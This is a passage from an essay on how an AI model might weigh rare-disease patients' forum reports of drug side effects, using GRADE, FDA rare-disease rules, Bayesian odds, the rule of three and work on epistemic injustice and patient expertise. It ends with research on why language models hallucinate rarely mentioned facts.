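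The rules make an exception for harms that only treated people can suffer. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of more than 97,000 people who had outpatient colonoscopies. It had no comparison group, but people who haven't had a colonoscopy rarely bleed from the bowel or perforate it in any given month, so the study's rates (1.64 bleeds and 0.85 perforations per 1,000) were as trustworthy as those from a good trial. Similarly, if members of the muscle disease group had reported sores where they inject the drug, nobody would need a control group to know that the injections caused them. The exception doesn't cover fainting, because people also faint without taking any drug.

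Some researchers think GRADE is unfair to rare diseases. *Exploring the feasibility of using the ICER Evidence Rating Matrix* criticises it for penalising large observational studies, even those that enrol every patient with a disease. The criticism is partly fair, because a study that enrols everybody can't have picked unusual patients. But even in such a study, the patients who got the drug may have been sicker than those who did not.

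Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) reserve strong guideline recommendations mostly for evidence of high or moderate certainty. When certainty is low, the recommendation is nearly always conditional, which means the right choice may differ from one patient to another.

### Observations and opinions

When a guideline panel has almost no studies to read, it has to ask people what they have seen. Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman (2019), in *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines*, argue that panels should collect experts' observations but not their conclusions. They count patients as experts on conditions they have lived with. In their example, a man gives evidence when he says that a screening test found his prostate cancer and that he is alive ten years later, but he gives an opinion if he says that screening saved his life.

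A patient's report that "I fainted twice in the week after my first dose" is evidence, but the conclusion that "this drug makes you faint" is an opinion.

Schünemann and colleagues used a standard form to ask specialists on a guideline panel how many patients they had seen and how large an effect each treatment had. The guideline was for catastrophic antiphospholipid syndrome, in which blood clots form in several organs at once and about half of patients die. According to Pai and colleagues, only one specialist had any experience with the drug rituximab. Many of the panel admitted that their view of the evidence changed once they saw their own experience in rough numbers. Counting would probably also change forum members' impression that "lots of us faint on this".

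The panel still rated these observations as very low certainty. Schünemann and colleagues expect their method to reduce the influence of experts, because it shows how little evidence supports some opinions. Readers of ordinary guidelines often can't tell how much evidence is behind an opinion. *What does expert opinion in guidelines mean?* found that 907 of the 2,390 recommendations in 69 guidelines were labelled "expert opinion", and 91% of those gave no rationale for the label. A patient group that has counted its cases carefully may have better evidence than such a recommendation.

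Panels can also borrow evidence from more common diseases. For a guideline on how to organise care for haemophilia, an inherited bleeding disorder, researchers gathered reviews of team care for heart failure, chronic lung disease, asthma and diabetes. The panel had to decide whether these diseases were similar enough to haemophilia before it saw the results, so that nobody could pick reviews because they liked the results. In the fainting case, an assistant could look up whether related drugs cause fainting in people with other diseases. This would give it a starting estimate that does not depend on the forum.

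Pai and colleagues show that these methods are workable, but they tested them only on three guidelines they wrote themselves, and they did not check whether the recommendations turned out to be right. There is also no agreed way to judge such guidelines. *A systematic scoping review on quality criteria for clinical practice guidelines* found no quality criteria designed for rare diseases.

### Effects too large to need a trial

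Some effects are so large that nobody needs a trial to believe in them. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, tell of a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. The child's mother closed the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came out within ten seconds. If it had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put for 720 periods of ten seconds. Dividing the rate of success during treatment by the rate before gives

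(1 ÷ 1) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 720) = 1,440.

The 0.5 replaces zero because division by zero is undefined. Glasziou and colleagues warn that people report successes more often than failures, so a single story makes a treatment look more effective than it is. The trick worked for 15 of the 19 children in one series, and they consider that enough to recommend it without a trial.

A slower effect can also give a high ratio. If a port-wine stain, a dark red birthmark, has not changed for ten years and fades within three months of laser treatment, the same calculation gives a ratio of 80. Glasziou and colleagues suggest that a ratio above 10 very probably reflects a real effect, if the chance of seeing such a difference by luck is below 1%. Hidden differences between patients can easily produce a ratio of 2 but would have to be implausibly large to produce a ratio of 10. Observational studies of hormone replacement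 therapy and of beta carotene, which badly misled doctors, found ratios of only about 2.

GRADE is less strict, and reviewers can consider raising the rating of a rigorous observational study by one level if the ratio is above 2 and by two levels if it is above 5. The misleading studies of hormones and beta carotene were close to the first threshold, so a ratio just above 2 deserves little trust when the data come from a forum.

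The calculation only works if the background is stable. A bead doesn't fall out and go back in, but people with this muscle disease might faint now and then without any drug. Suppose a woman who faints twice a year faints in her first week on the drug. She had about a 4% chance of fainting that week anyway, so her case does not meet the 1% condition, even though her rate rose 26-fold, from 2 in 52 weeks to 1 in one week. Among 200 people like her, about eight would faint in their first week by coincidence, and any of them might understandably blame the drug.

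### Stopping the drug and starting it again

A patient can learn more by stopping the drug and later taking it again, steps that drug safety specialists call dechallenge and rechallenge. Stopping alone shows little when a symptom comes and goes, because it might have ceased anyway. A symptom that returns when the patient restarts the drug is stronger evidence, because a coincidence would have to fall in that particular week. A woman who faints twice a year has only about a 1 in 700 chance of fainting by coincidence both in the week she starts the drug and in the week she restarts it.

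The true odds are less impressive than that. Someone who expects to faint may feel faint from worry. People whose symptoms didn't return have less to write about, so a forum will contain more reports of symptoms returning after re-exposure than of symptoms staying away. A formal version of the test, called an n-of-1 trial, addresses both problems. One patient alternates between the drug and a placebo in random order, without knowing which is which, and reports the result either way. Whicher and colleagues describe a framework in which these trials, like crossover trials, require a stable disease and an effect that wears off quickly. Fainting in the first week would probably meet these conditions, but slow decline, as in the ALS patients who took lithium, would not.

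Restarting a drug after a serious reaction can be dangerous, and after a severe allergic reaction it can kill. An assistant should look for re-exposures that have already happened, such as when a patient resumed the drug after a pharmacy ran out or a surgeon paused it for an operation, and should not suggest that anyone try one.

### What regulators accept for very small populations

Regulators face a similar problem when a company wants to sell a drug for a disease that only a few hundred people have. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a process for such drugs, described in *CDER/CBER Rare Disease Evidence Principles (RDEP)*. To qualify, a drug must correct a known inborn genetic defect or replace the protein missing because of it. The disease must generally affect fewer than 1,000 people in the United States and lead to serious disability or death fairly quickly,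 and patients must have no adequate alternative.

For such a drug, the FDA expects that one well-controlled study may be enough, and everyone in that study may receive the drug. The company must also provide strong confirmatory evidence, which can come from laboratory models, the drug's measured effect on the disease process, or case reports. The legal standard of effectiveness stays the same, so case reports can support a study but can't replace it.

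The FDA also encourages companies to use patient experience data, for instance from sessions where patients describe life with the disease, but does not include these data among its examples of confirmatory evidence. In an ordinary trial, though, patients' own accounts can determine whether a drug succeeds. In its revised draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the FDA prefers to judge drugs by how patients feel, function or survive, and accepts patients' own ratings of their symptoms as a measure. Unlike forum members, patients in a trial all answer the same questions at set times, whether or not they feel better.

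According to the same draft, researchers can compare treated patients with people outside the trial if several conditions hold. Doctors must understand well how the disease develops without treatment. The two groups must be very similar and receive very similar other treatments, and researchers must measure the outcome and start follow-up in much the same way for both. The effect must also be so large that bias could hardly explain all of it, which is close to Glasziou and colleagues' argument. A patient group with a good registry could meet several of these conditions, but a thread of posts would meet almost none.

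Several of these rules changed in 2026 or may change soon. In February the FDA's leaders signalled that one trial with confirmatory evidence would become the default even for common diseases, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026). If that happens, needing only one trial will no longer be a special allowance for companies developing rare disease drugs. That month the FDA (2026) also issued draft guidance on therapies made for individual patients, such as genome editing, where randomised trials are not feasible. RAPS's *Docket commenters call for flexibility in rare disease trial design and evidence* reports that people who commented to the agency on rare disease trials broadly supported flexibility, and that a few asked it to reconsider its focus on randomisation.

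On 14 October the FDA (2026) announced a Rare Disease Framework Initiative to rethink how companies develop drugs for rare diseases. Jensen (2026) reports in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* that one analyst expected the initiative to leave investors with less of a "guessing game". An assistant that relies on its training data could easily describe rules that no longer apply.

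These standards are for deciding whether a drug works well enough to sell. Regulators ask for much less evidence of side effects at first. They accept reports of suspected reactions directly from patients and treat them as a reason to investigate. The question about fainting is about a side effect, so it would make little sense for an assistant to ignore the ten posts just because they aren't strong enough evidence to approve a drug.

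### What can go wrong with a report

FDA regulations require researchers to separate a drug's effect from "spontaneous change in the course of the disease, placebo effect, or biased observation". All three can distort forum posts, and published case reports share more of these weaknesses than readers might expect of journal articles.

| Source of error | Example from the fainting case | Do published case reports share it? |
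|---|---|---|
| Who joins | People who do well on the drug never look for a support group. | Yes. Specialist centres attract unusual patients. |
| Who posts | Members who faint write about it, and the others have nothing to tell. | Yes. Doctors write up what surprises them. |
| Recall | After reading the thread, a man moves a faint he had in March to his first week on the drug. | Partly. Records fix some dates, but doctors also rely on what patients remember. |
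| Natural fluctuation | A woman starts the drug during a bad month, when she would have fainted anyway. | Yes. A report on one patient has no comparison group. |
| Survivors | A member who died after a fall can't post. | Less. Doctors also report deaths. |
| Copied reports | Four members retell one man's story, and it looks like five cases. | Yes. One patient can appear in a case report, a review and a registry. |
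| Commercial interest | A company with a rival drug pays the member who started the thread. | Yes. Companies sometimes fund reports on their own products. |

Most of these errors make the drug look more dangerous than it is, but the absence of reports from members who died makes it look safer. Missing deaths also make a treatment look more effective than it is, so an assistant can't discount every patient claim by the same amount.

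Pai and colleagues found copied reports in a professional database, the international registry for catastrophic antiphospholipid syndrome. The registry holds data on more than 500 patients, and its staff regularly search the literature for cases to add. The guideline panel looked at both the published studies and the registry, so it probably saw some patients twice. An assistant that retrieves a case report, a review article and a patient association's leaflet may likewise have found the same patient three times.

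Companies and journals also filter the evidence from proper trials. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA. The agency judged 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, which it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they had been positive. A reader of the journals would have seen 48 apparently positive trials and three others.

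Members might also notice that those on higher doses faint more. Reviewers normally take this as a sign that the drug causes the fainting, but in this disease the weakest patients may get the highest doses and may also faint the most. Researchers mistook a similar pattern for cause and effect when pancreatic cancer seemed to increase with the amount of coffee people drank. The cause was smoking, and heavy smokers drank more coffee.

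A good case report deserves more weight than one patient's post, though it isn't proof. A doctor has confirmed the diagnosis, checked the dates and usually looked for other causes, such as a second drug.

### From ten reports to a probability

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how far a piece of evidence should change an estimate. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% means one chance for and nine against, or odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

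odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. Suppose an assistant starts with a 10% probability, based on related drugs, that this drug causes fainting. Each post is 1.5 times as likely to appear if the drug causes fainting as if it doesn't. This ratio is low because people with this disease sometimes faint anyway and would often blame a new drug.

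A single post that multiplies the odds by 1.5 is weak evidence, but ten independent posts of that strength multiply the odds by about 58. They would raise the probability of an idea from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to about 86% (odds of about 6.4 to 1).

But nine of the members may have read the first post before they wrote their own. Some may then have remembered a dizzy spell as a faint, and others may have passed on what a friend had said. If the ten posts contain only as much information as two independent ones, they multiply the odds by 2.25, and the probability that the drug causes fainting is 20%. A report from one member who stopped the drug, restarted it and fainted again would count for more. If her report alone has a likelihood ratio of 8, the probability is 47%.

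| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the drug causes fainting |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 1 | 10% |
| Ten posts that echo one thread and count as two | 2.25 | 20% |
| One re-exposure | 8 | 47% |
| Ten independent posts | about 58 | 86% |

An assistant can look for signs that patient reports are independent of each other. Posts written before a thread began can't have copied it, and posts in a French group are less likely to echo a thread in English. Reports that differ in their details are more likely to come from different people than reports that share an odd phrase.

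Reports may also fail to be independent even when nobody copied anyone else. If a well-known specialist warned all ten members that the drug might make them faint, each of them may have watched for it and noticed what others ignored. Their reports would then share a cause other than the drug.

### When a weak suspicion is enough to act on

The member who asked about fainting has to decide what to do, and 20% may be plenty for one decision and far too little for another. Suppose that taking the drug at bedtime would prevent the harm from fainting, and that this is a minor nuisance with a cost of 1. If the drug does cause fainting, the injuries and worry cost 20. The precaution is worthwhile when

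probability × harm avoided > cost of acting.

It is therefore worth doing whenever the probability is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. At 20%, she avoids an expected harm of 4 by accepting a burden of 1.

Stopping the drug would also prevent the harm, but she would lose the strength it gives her. If that loss counts as 15 and the harm as 20, she should stop only when the probability is above 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. At 20%, she would give up 15 to avoid an expected loss of 4. The single re-exposure brings the probability to 47%, which is still too low to justify stopping. Ten truly independent posts would justify it, since they would bring the probability to 86%.

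The 5% threshold is lower than the 10% the assistant started with, so she would have had good reason to take the drug at bedtime before anyone posted, if somebody had thought of it. When a precaution is easy and low-risk, patients' reports are often useful mainly because patients mention a possibility that no doctor had. The strength of their evidence matters more when acting on it would be risky or burdensome.

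These sums assume the precaution works every time. If bedtime doses prevented only half the harm, the threshold would double to 10%. People also differ in how bad they consider each outcome. Someone who lives alone at the top of a steep staircase might put the harm of fainting at 40, which would lower the threshold for stopping to 37.5%. Whicher and colleagues note that patients with few treatment options may accept more uncertainty about whether a treatment works than researchers usually do. An assistant can help estimate the probability, but only the patient can judge how bad most of the outcomes would be. The assistant can also suggest intermediate options, such as asking the doctor about a lower dose or measuring blood pressure before and after a dose.

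### "Nobody in our group has had this"

Patients also reassure each other. Suppose the same woman asks about liver damage, and a moderator answers that nobody in the group has had it. The rule of three shows how much this should reassure her. If none of *n* people has had a problem, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. This is because, if the rate is *p*, the chance that none of them has had the problem is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*.

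If 300 people have taken a drug without a problem, the rate of problems is probably below 1%, but if only 30 have, it could be as high as 10%. The median Facebook group for rare childhood diseases had 33 members, so even if every member took the same drug without a problem, it could still cause problems for one user in eleven.

The *n* in the rule includes only people who took the drug and would have noticed and mentioned the problem. If 60 members took it and half would have spoken up, *n* is effectively 30. Early liver damage often causes no symptoms, so members who never had a blood test could have it without knowing, and the moderator's answer is very weak evidence about it. The answer would be stronger evidence about a problem as obvious as fainting, unless the people who fainted had stopped the drug and left the group.

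The rule of three also applies to gaps in the literature. If the published case reports on the drug cover 12 patients and none of them fainted, the true rate could still be about 22% (the rule, which is a little rough for such small numbers, gives 25%). Even this assumes that the doctors asked about fainting and would have recorded it. An assistant would be accurate in saying "there is no evidence that this drug causes fainting", but many readers would take that to mean the drug is safe.

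### Nobody knows these ratios

The obvious objection to this arithmetic is that the numbers are made up. No study has measured how much more likely a forum post about fainting is when the drug is the cause, so 1.5 is a guess. Small errors in such guesses grow when the assistant multiplies them together.

| Likelihood ratio of one post | Ten independent posts | Ten posts that count as two |
|---|---|---|
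| 1.2 | 41% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 86% | 20% |
| 2 | 99% | 31% |

The objection is right about ten independent posts. Depending on a guess that nobody can check, the drug is either probably not the cause or almost certainly the cause, and the decision whether to stop it depends on the same guess. An assistant that told a patient "86%" would be giving a more precise figure than the evidence supports.

But for the echoed thread, the choice of ratio doesn't change what the patient should do. All three estimates are above 5%, so the precaution is worthwhile, and all three are far below 75%, so she should keep taking the drug. An assistant can do the calculation with a pessimistic guess and an optimistic one, and trust the advice when both lead to the same decision. If they lead to different decisions, it should say that the evidence can't settle the matter.

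The starting estimate should be tested the same way. If nothing about related drugs suggested fainting and the assistant started at 1%, the echoed thread would raise the probability only to about 2%, and even the bedtime dose would not be worth the trouble. Balfour and colleagues recommend that patients help examine the prior assumptions in Bayesian trials. Patients might know, for example, that people with this disease have always fainted in hot weather, which would make the drug a less likely cause.

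We can draw some conclusions without exact numbers. Copied reports count for less than independent ones, and a symptom that returns when the patient takes the drug again counts for more than one that only followed the first dose. If a post is equally likely whether or not the drug caused the symptom, its likelihood ratio is 1, and even a thousand such posts aren't evidence either way.

A more serious problem with multiplying ratios is that it ignores everyone who didn't post. If 200 people have started the drug and each of them faints twice a year, about eight should faint in their first week by coincidence, so ten reports are hardly surprising. If only 20 people have started it, coincidence would produce fewer than one, and ten reports would be very strong evidence. Because the posts are the same in both cases, an assistant should try to find out how many people have taken the drug before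 it counts the posts.

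## When should an assistant defer to a patient's experience?

The calculation for the fainting case treats a patient's report like any other evidence. Deferring to patients also means moving one's judgement towards theirs because of who they are. An assistant has good reason to defer on questions patients can answer from their own observation, such as how a symptom feels, but much less reason on questions that require comparing people, such as whether a drug works. Patients often make both kinds of claim in one sentence.

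### Experience and expertise

The sociologist Thomasina Borkman introduced the idea of experiential knowledge in a 1976 article on self-help groups, meaning what people learn by going through something themselves rather than by reasoning or from others. By that definition, a forum member who passes on a friend's story isn't offering experiential knowledge. Borkman also noticed that people tend to be certain of what they have learned this way. An assistant can infer little from their certainty, since people can be just as sure of a mistaken explanation as of what happened to them. She thought groups could make up for the limits of one person's experience, because members who compare stories learn what they have in common and what is peculiar to each of them.

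Experience doesn't always produce expertise. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) point out that someone could spend years lying in bed in the morning without becoming an expert at it, because there is no skill to learn. They distinguish interactional expertise, which is knowing enough about a field to hold an interesting conversation with the people who work in it, from contributory expertise, which is knowing enough to add to the work itself.

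Collins and Evans's main example is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from Chernobyl contaminated their hills. The farmers knew how their sheep lived and how rainwater behaved on the hills, which mattered for limiting the contamination, but government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans conclude that the farmers had contributory expertise without certificates, and that the scientists should have added the farmers' knowledge to their own. Researchers did listen to AIDS activists in San Francisco, but only after the activists had learned the language of the science.

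On this view, relevant experience matters more than qualifications, and scientists have no special authority outside their specialism. A patient who has lived with a rare disease for twenty years may be an expert on it, while a family doctor who has never seen it isn't. The doctor still knows about hearts, kidneys and drug doses, which matter in any disease. A language model has neither had a disease nor treated one, so it can probably have interactional expertise at most.

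Collins and Evans also separate expertise from the right to a say. Suppose London financiers had bought the farms just before Chernobyl and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have gained the owners' rights, but the farmers would still have had all the knowledge. In medicine, the patient has the rights and often some of the knowledge too, which makes the two easy to confuse. A newly diagnosed patient, for example, has every right to refuse a treatment but may know almost nothing about the disease.

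### Epistemic injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term "epistemic injustice" for "a wrong done to someone specifically in their capacity as a knower". Her main examples came from racism and sexism. *Epistemic Injustice and Illness* (Kidd and Carel, 2016) applies the idea to people with chronic illnesses.

Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility. This may have happened to a woman with a mitochondrial disease who told Soriano-Martin and colleagues that she had waited 14 years for a diagnosis. Each time she described her symptoms, her doctor told her everything was normal. She stopped going to appointments "out of shame and feeling like a liar".

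Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people can't make sense of an experience, or can't get others to understand it, because society lacks the concepts or ignores the ones they use. Fricker adds that prejudice must help sustain this gap in understanding. In the same interviews, a man who had waited 28 years for a diagnosis of glycogenosis, an inherited disorder of sugar storage, said that you don't know how to explain what is happening to you, and that in the end "they make you believe that your situation is normal". A diagnosis can turn confusing symptoms into an illness that people understand, according to *Patients, clinicians and open notes*. Without one, this man could hardly make a claim that anyone could believe or doubt.

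Kidd and Carel think ill people can usually describe their experiences, but that medicine gives those descriptions little weight. They cite a 1984 study of 74 visits to doctors, in which patients spoke for an average of 18 seconds before the first interruption and only 17 finished their opening statement. An assistant can let people finish because no other patients are waiting, but it may still discount what they tell it. Kidd and Carel describe an "informational prejudice", in which a group decides in advance that certain people have nothing relevant to offer. An assistant that retrieves only journal articles would exclude patients' accounts in much the same way, even if none of its developers thought badly of patients.

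Kidd and Carel accept that many patients understand parts of their illness less well than their doctors do. They object only to treating patients as inferior sources on everything.

*Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* (Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen, 2025) found no study that measured how common epistemic injustice is in medicine, though later papers often cite earlier ones as if they had established this. It also argues that many published examples don't meet Fricker's definition, which requires prejudice about the kind of person who is speaking and so excludes honest mistakes.

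Carel and Kidd describe a woman who told a doctor that it "really, really hurts" as he stitched her after childbirth. He answered that he was nearly finished. They present this as a failure to take her pain seriously. Nielsen and colleagues reply that, if he had one stitch left, an anaesthetic would have meant at least two more needle pricks. He may have believed her completely and still decided to carry on, in which case his fault was failing to explain why.

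The same doubt applies to the woman with mitochondrial disease. Her doctor may have thought her a complainer or may have trusted normal test results, and the interview gives only her side. Either way, the doctor took normal tests to mean that nothing was wrong, and an assistant can avoid that mistake without judging the doctor's motives. When routine tests seldom detect a disease, a normal result is weak evidence against the patient's account.

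Nielsen and colleagues also defend doctors who set aside some of what patients say. They quote one who ignores remarks such as "when I eat lettuce my elbow hurts", and argue that deciding what is relevant takes medical expertise. That is reasonable when the doctor knows the disease, but with a rare disease the doctor may not know which details matter. For example, people with hereditary fructose intolerance become ill from fruit and sugar, so a patient's remark that they have always hated sweets can be the clue to the diagnosis.

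### What people can't learn from their own case

People can report a symptom accurately and still be wrong about its cause. In the British dispute over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, most of the people who spoke against the vaccine in the media were parents of autistic children. Their obvious sincerity gave them more authority than the unemotional experts had, according to the Open University's *The MMR vaccine*. These parents knew when their child had changed, but they could not tell from the timing that the vaccine was responsible, because children receive it at about the age when parents often first notice signs of autism. Large studies that compared vaccinated with unvaccinated children found no link.

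Collins told Times Higher Education, in *Expert opinions*, that his fellow social scientists had been good at representing the parents' views but not at thinking about the dispute as a matter of scientific knowledge.

Patients with the same disease also disagree. A writer who had Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, says in Healthy Debate's *patients as experts* (2019) that they know more about the disease than most people but know only one case really well. Some patients learn everything they can about their disease, while others learn the minimum and put their energy elsewhere. The writer asks which of them is the expert at living with it. An assistant that tells a user what "the community" recommends may be passing on the views of the patients who chose to learn the most about the disease.

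These people are also easier for researchers to find. *Long-Term Condition Self-Management Support in Online Communities* (Allen, Vassilev and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 21 studies. In 18 of them, the researchers had no direct contact with members and could use only what members chose to post. Spokespeople may also talk differently from other patients. Collins and Evans mention the objection that the AIDS activists got into the scientific discussion only by taking on the scientists' manner, and perhaps their opinions. Posts in medical language are probably easier for an assistant to retrieve and understand, but the patients who write them may not speak for members who write "my legs went funny again".

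### How patients' advice differs from clinicians'

Hartzler and Pratt (2011), in *Managing the Personal Side of Health*, tested whether patients act as amateur doctors, giving each other a simpler version of clinicians' advice. They studied breast cancer, which is not rare. They compared patients' advice from three message boards and two books by cancer survivors with clinicians' advice from an ask-the-doctor board and a popular book, *Dr. Susan Love's Breast Book*. This material contained 7,209 recommendations across 735 threads and book sections.

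| | Patient sources | Clinician sources |
|---|---|---|
| Threads and sections mainly about medical topics | 28% | 82% |
| Threads and sections mainly about personal topics | 56% | 8% |
| Recommendations that give facts or opinions | 32% | 50% |
| Recommendations that suggest something to do | 29% | 16% |
| Suggested actions told as a personal story | 43% | 4% |

Patients wrote about working during chemotherapy, what to tell their children, and where to find a good wig shop, while clinicians explained tests, diagnoses and treatments. They noticed different things even when they wrote about the same subject. For example, a patient's book and the clinician's book each had a checklist for choosing a doctor, but only the patient's included availability and payment options.

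The contrast is probably less sharp than it appears from the totals. Most of the personal material came from the two patient books. On the message boards, which are closer to what an assistant would retrieve, 46% of threads were mainly medical and 35% mainly personal. Also, 91% of the clinicians' recommendations came from a single book. Hartzler and Pratt left out threads that offered only emotional support, and they did not check whether any of the advice was correct.

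Women with breast cancer could look up medical information in a standard book. Most rare diseases have no such book, so their patient forums probably contain more medical discussion, and an assistant can't assume that patients will discuss only everyday matters.

Clinicians mostly wrote "you should", while patients often described what they had done in the same situation and how it went. Some patients also warned that everyone's experience is different, or said that the information came from their oncologist. If an assistant condenses twenty such stories into "patients recommend", it turns observations into advice and drops the details that would help a reader judge them.

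### Deference by kind of question

Suppose a man has hypokalaemic periodic paralysis, a rare inherited muscle disease. During an attack, potassium moves from his blood into his muscles, which go limp for hours or even days.

| Question | What he can know himself | What takes a measurement or comparison | How far to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does an attack feel like? | His thighs feel heavy before they stop moving. | How low his potassium is | Almost completely |
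| How does he manage day to day? | Which routine gets him through a working week | Whether the routine suits others or does slow harm | A lot |
| Which services fail? | The emergency department left him for six hours. | Whether it treats other patients any better | A lot on what happened, less on why |
| What triggers an attack? | What he ate and did the day before | How often he did the same and had no attack | Moderately |
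| Does a treatment work? | He took a tablet and recovered by noon. | Whether he would have recovered by noon anyway | A little |
| What is the prognosis? | How his own disease has gone so far | What happens to most people who have it | Very little |

Nobody else can feel a patient's symptoms, so an assistant has almost no basis for disputing how the patient says they feel. It should be more careful with what patients infer from those feelings. For example, someone whose heart seems to be racing may have a normal pulse of 80.

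Patients deserve a lot of deference on daily management because they get so much practice at it. Allen and colleagues note that people with long-term conditions spend far more time looking after themselves than they spend with professionals. But even a practised patient wouldn't notice some harms. For example, Hartzler and Pratt's material includes advice to put a pillow under the seat belt after a mastectomy. A woman who tries this knows at once whether the belt hurts less, but she can't learn from ordinary journeys whether the padding would make it less effective in a crash. An assistant can pass on such tips freely once it has checked for dangers that patients wouldn't notice.

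Patients also see failures that never reach a service's records. When the woman with mitochondrial disease stopped going to her appointments, her file may well have looked like that of someone who had got better. *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry* gives the example of wheelchair users' knowledge of how wheelchairs move through physical spaces. A wheelchair user's report that she can't get into a clinic doesn't need a controlled study to support it. Patients are less well placed to say what the service should do instead. Similarly, Collins and Evans point out that residents in a planning dispute know exactly how a quarry would harm their area but may know little about how it would help the wider region.

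Triggers are harder to judge because a patient's account usually includes an explanation. If the man says that pasta paralysed him, an assistant should believe that he ate pasta and woke up unable to move. To learn whether the pasta was responsible, he also needs to count the nights when he ate it and nothing happened. If he has pasta on six nights out of ten, about six attacks in ten will follow pasta even if it has no effect. His explanation is plausible because starchy meals are a known trigger in this disease, and giving up pasta at night is a small sacrifice. Deference becomes a greater burden as the list of suspected triggers grows, and parents who accept every one may end up keeping a child away from sport, parties and most kinds of food.

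Comparative studies are usually needed to tell whether a treatment works, except when the effect is as quick and obvious as a bead coming out of a child's nose. But patients know better than anyone whether a treatment is worth the trouble it causes them. A drug may reduce attacks by a third in a trial and still leave someone too drowsy to work. An assistant should defer to that person on whether having fewer attacks is worth the drowsiness.

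A patient group is a poor guide to prognosis because of who belongs to it. Members who have posted about their ALS for ten years have survived that long, and someone diagnosed last week could easily take them as typical. A group made up mostly of bereaved parents could make a disease seem deadlier than it is. Only a study that follows everyone from diagnosis can give fair odds. But patients do know what the possible outcomes are like to live with. A person who has used a ventilator at home for five years can describe that life better than a doctor who sees ventilators only in intensive care.

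### When the patient knows more than the doctor

Suppose the man with periodic paralysis has had dozens of attacks and read most of the papers on his disease. His doctor has never treated anyone else with it. Potassium by mouth usually shortens his attacks, and he wants to take much larger doses at home, as some members of his online group do. The doctor refuses to approve the larger doses, because too much potassium can stop the heart. The man asks an assistant which of them is right.

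There is a good case for siding with the man who wants a larger dose of potassium. He knows more about the disease than his doctor, and by Collins and Evans's standard a medical degree alone doesn't make the doctor an expert on it. The doctor may be refusing because the disease is unfamiliar. The man lies paralysed for hours, and he would bear the risk of the larger dose. If everyone refuses him, he may take it anyway without telling anyone, since potassium salts are sold as a salt substitute.

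He would also have some reason to distrust a refusal. For *Integrating patient perspectives in medical decision-making* (2019), Babac, von Friedrichs and colleagues interviewed 55 patients with rare diseases, 13 relatives and 33 health professionals in Germany. Misdiagnoses had damaged patients' trust, and some patients were disappointed when doctors refused them a treatment as too risky because of their age or other illnesses. Patients trusted doctors more when the doctors admitted the limits of their knowledge and contacted someone who knew more.

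But knowing more than the doctor doesn't mean he knows enough. He can't feel how much potassium is in his blood, and both very low and very high levels cause weakness, so he might respond to an overdose by taking more. As an attack ends, potassium also moves back out of the muscles, which can raise the level in his blood further. His experience covers only the doses he has already taken, and the group members who recommend larger doses are those who weren't harmed, or didn't notice any harm. The doctor has probably treated people with dangerously high potassium from more common causes, and that experience applies here even though the disease is unfamiliar.

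Nielsen and colleagues add that a doctor takes on responsibility for a patient's care, and they favour shared decisions that balance the patient's autonomy against some paternalism. The man's right to refuse treatment doesn't oblige a doctor to prescribe whatever he asks for.

The arguments against the larger dose are stronger than those for it. An assistant should not side with the patient just because he plainly knows more than his doctor, since that does not show that the larger dose is safe. It should defer to him on most other points, including what his attacks are like, whether the current dose leaves him helpless for too long, and how much risk he would accept to shorten the attacks. A specialist who has treated many people with the disease could settle much of the dispute, ideally after measuring his potassium and heart rhythm during an attack. If the specialist supported the larger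 dose, the doctor would have little reason left to refuse it.

Some rare diseases have no specialist, so the patient may be the best-informed person available. But the patient may still not know whether a treatment is safe, and having no one better informed to ask doesn't make it safer.

The same man may ask emergency staff not to give him a glucose drip because the last one made him weaker. He is right about the danger, since glucose makes the body release insulin, which drives more potassium into the muscles. But the staff don't need to know that to listen to him. They can usually give a different fluid, so they would lose very little even if he were wrong.

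## What do AI assistants know about rare diseases, and do they know what they do not know?

An assistant can weigh a patient's report against its own knowledge only if it can tell what it doesn't know. The best models of early 2025 could name most of the genes behind rare diseases but only a small part of the recorded symptoms. Current models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know an answer, though the test that showed this covers general knowledge, not rare diseases.

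### Why models err on rarely mentioned facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times in May 2025, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

They trace such errors to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. A model that has read enough text rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so a sentence with the wrong date looks as plausible as one with the right date, and a model that never read the right one can't tell them apart.

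Kalai and colleagues make this precise by imagining a quiz in which half the statements are true and half are false. They prove that, apart from some usually small corrections,

share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of quiz statements the model misjudges.

If the model is no better than a coin toss at judging whether statements about some kind of fact are true, it gets half of them wrong, so nearly everything it generates about such facts will be false.

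Alan Turing found a way to estimate what a sample has missed. If one in five birds on a birdwatcher's list is the only one of its species, roughly one in five of the next sightings will be of a new species. Kalai and colleagues similarly estimate how often a model will face a question that its training text never answered. They use the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples that contain the only answer to their question. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

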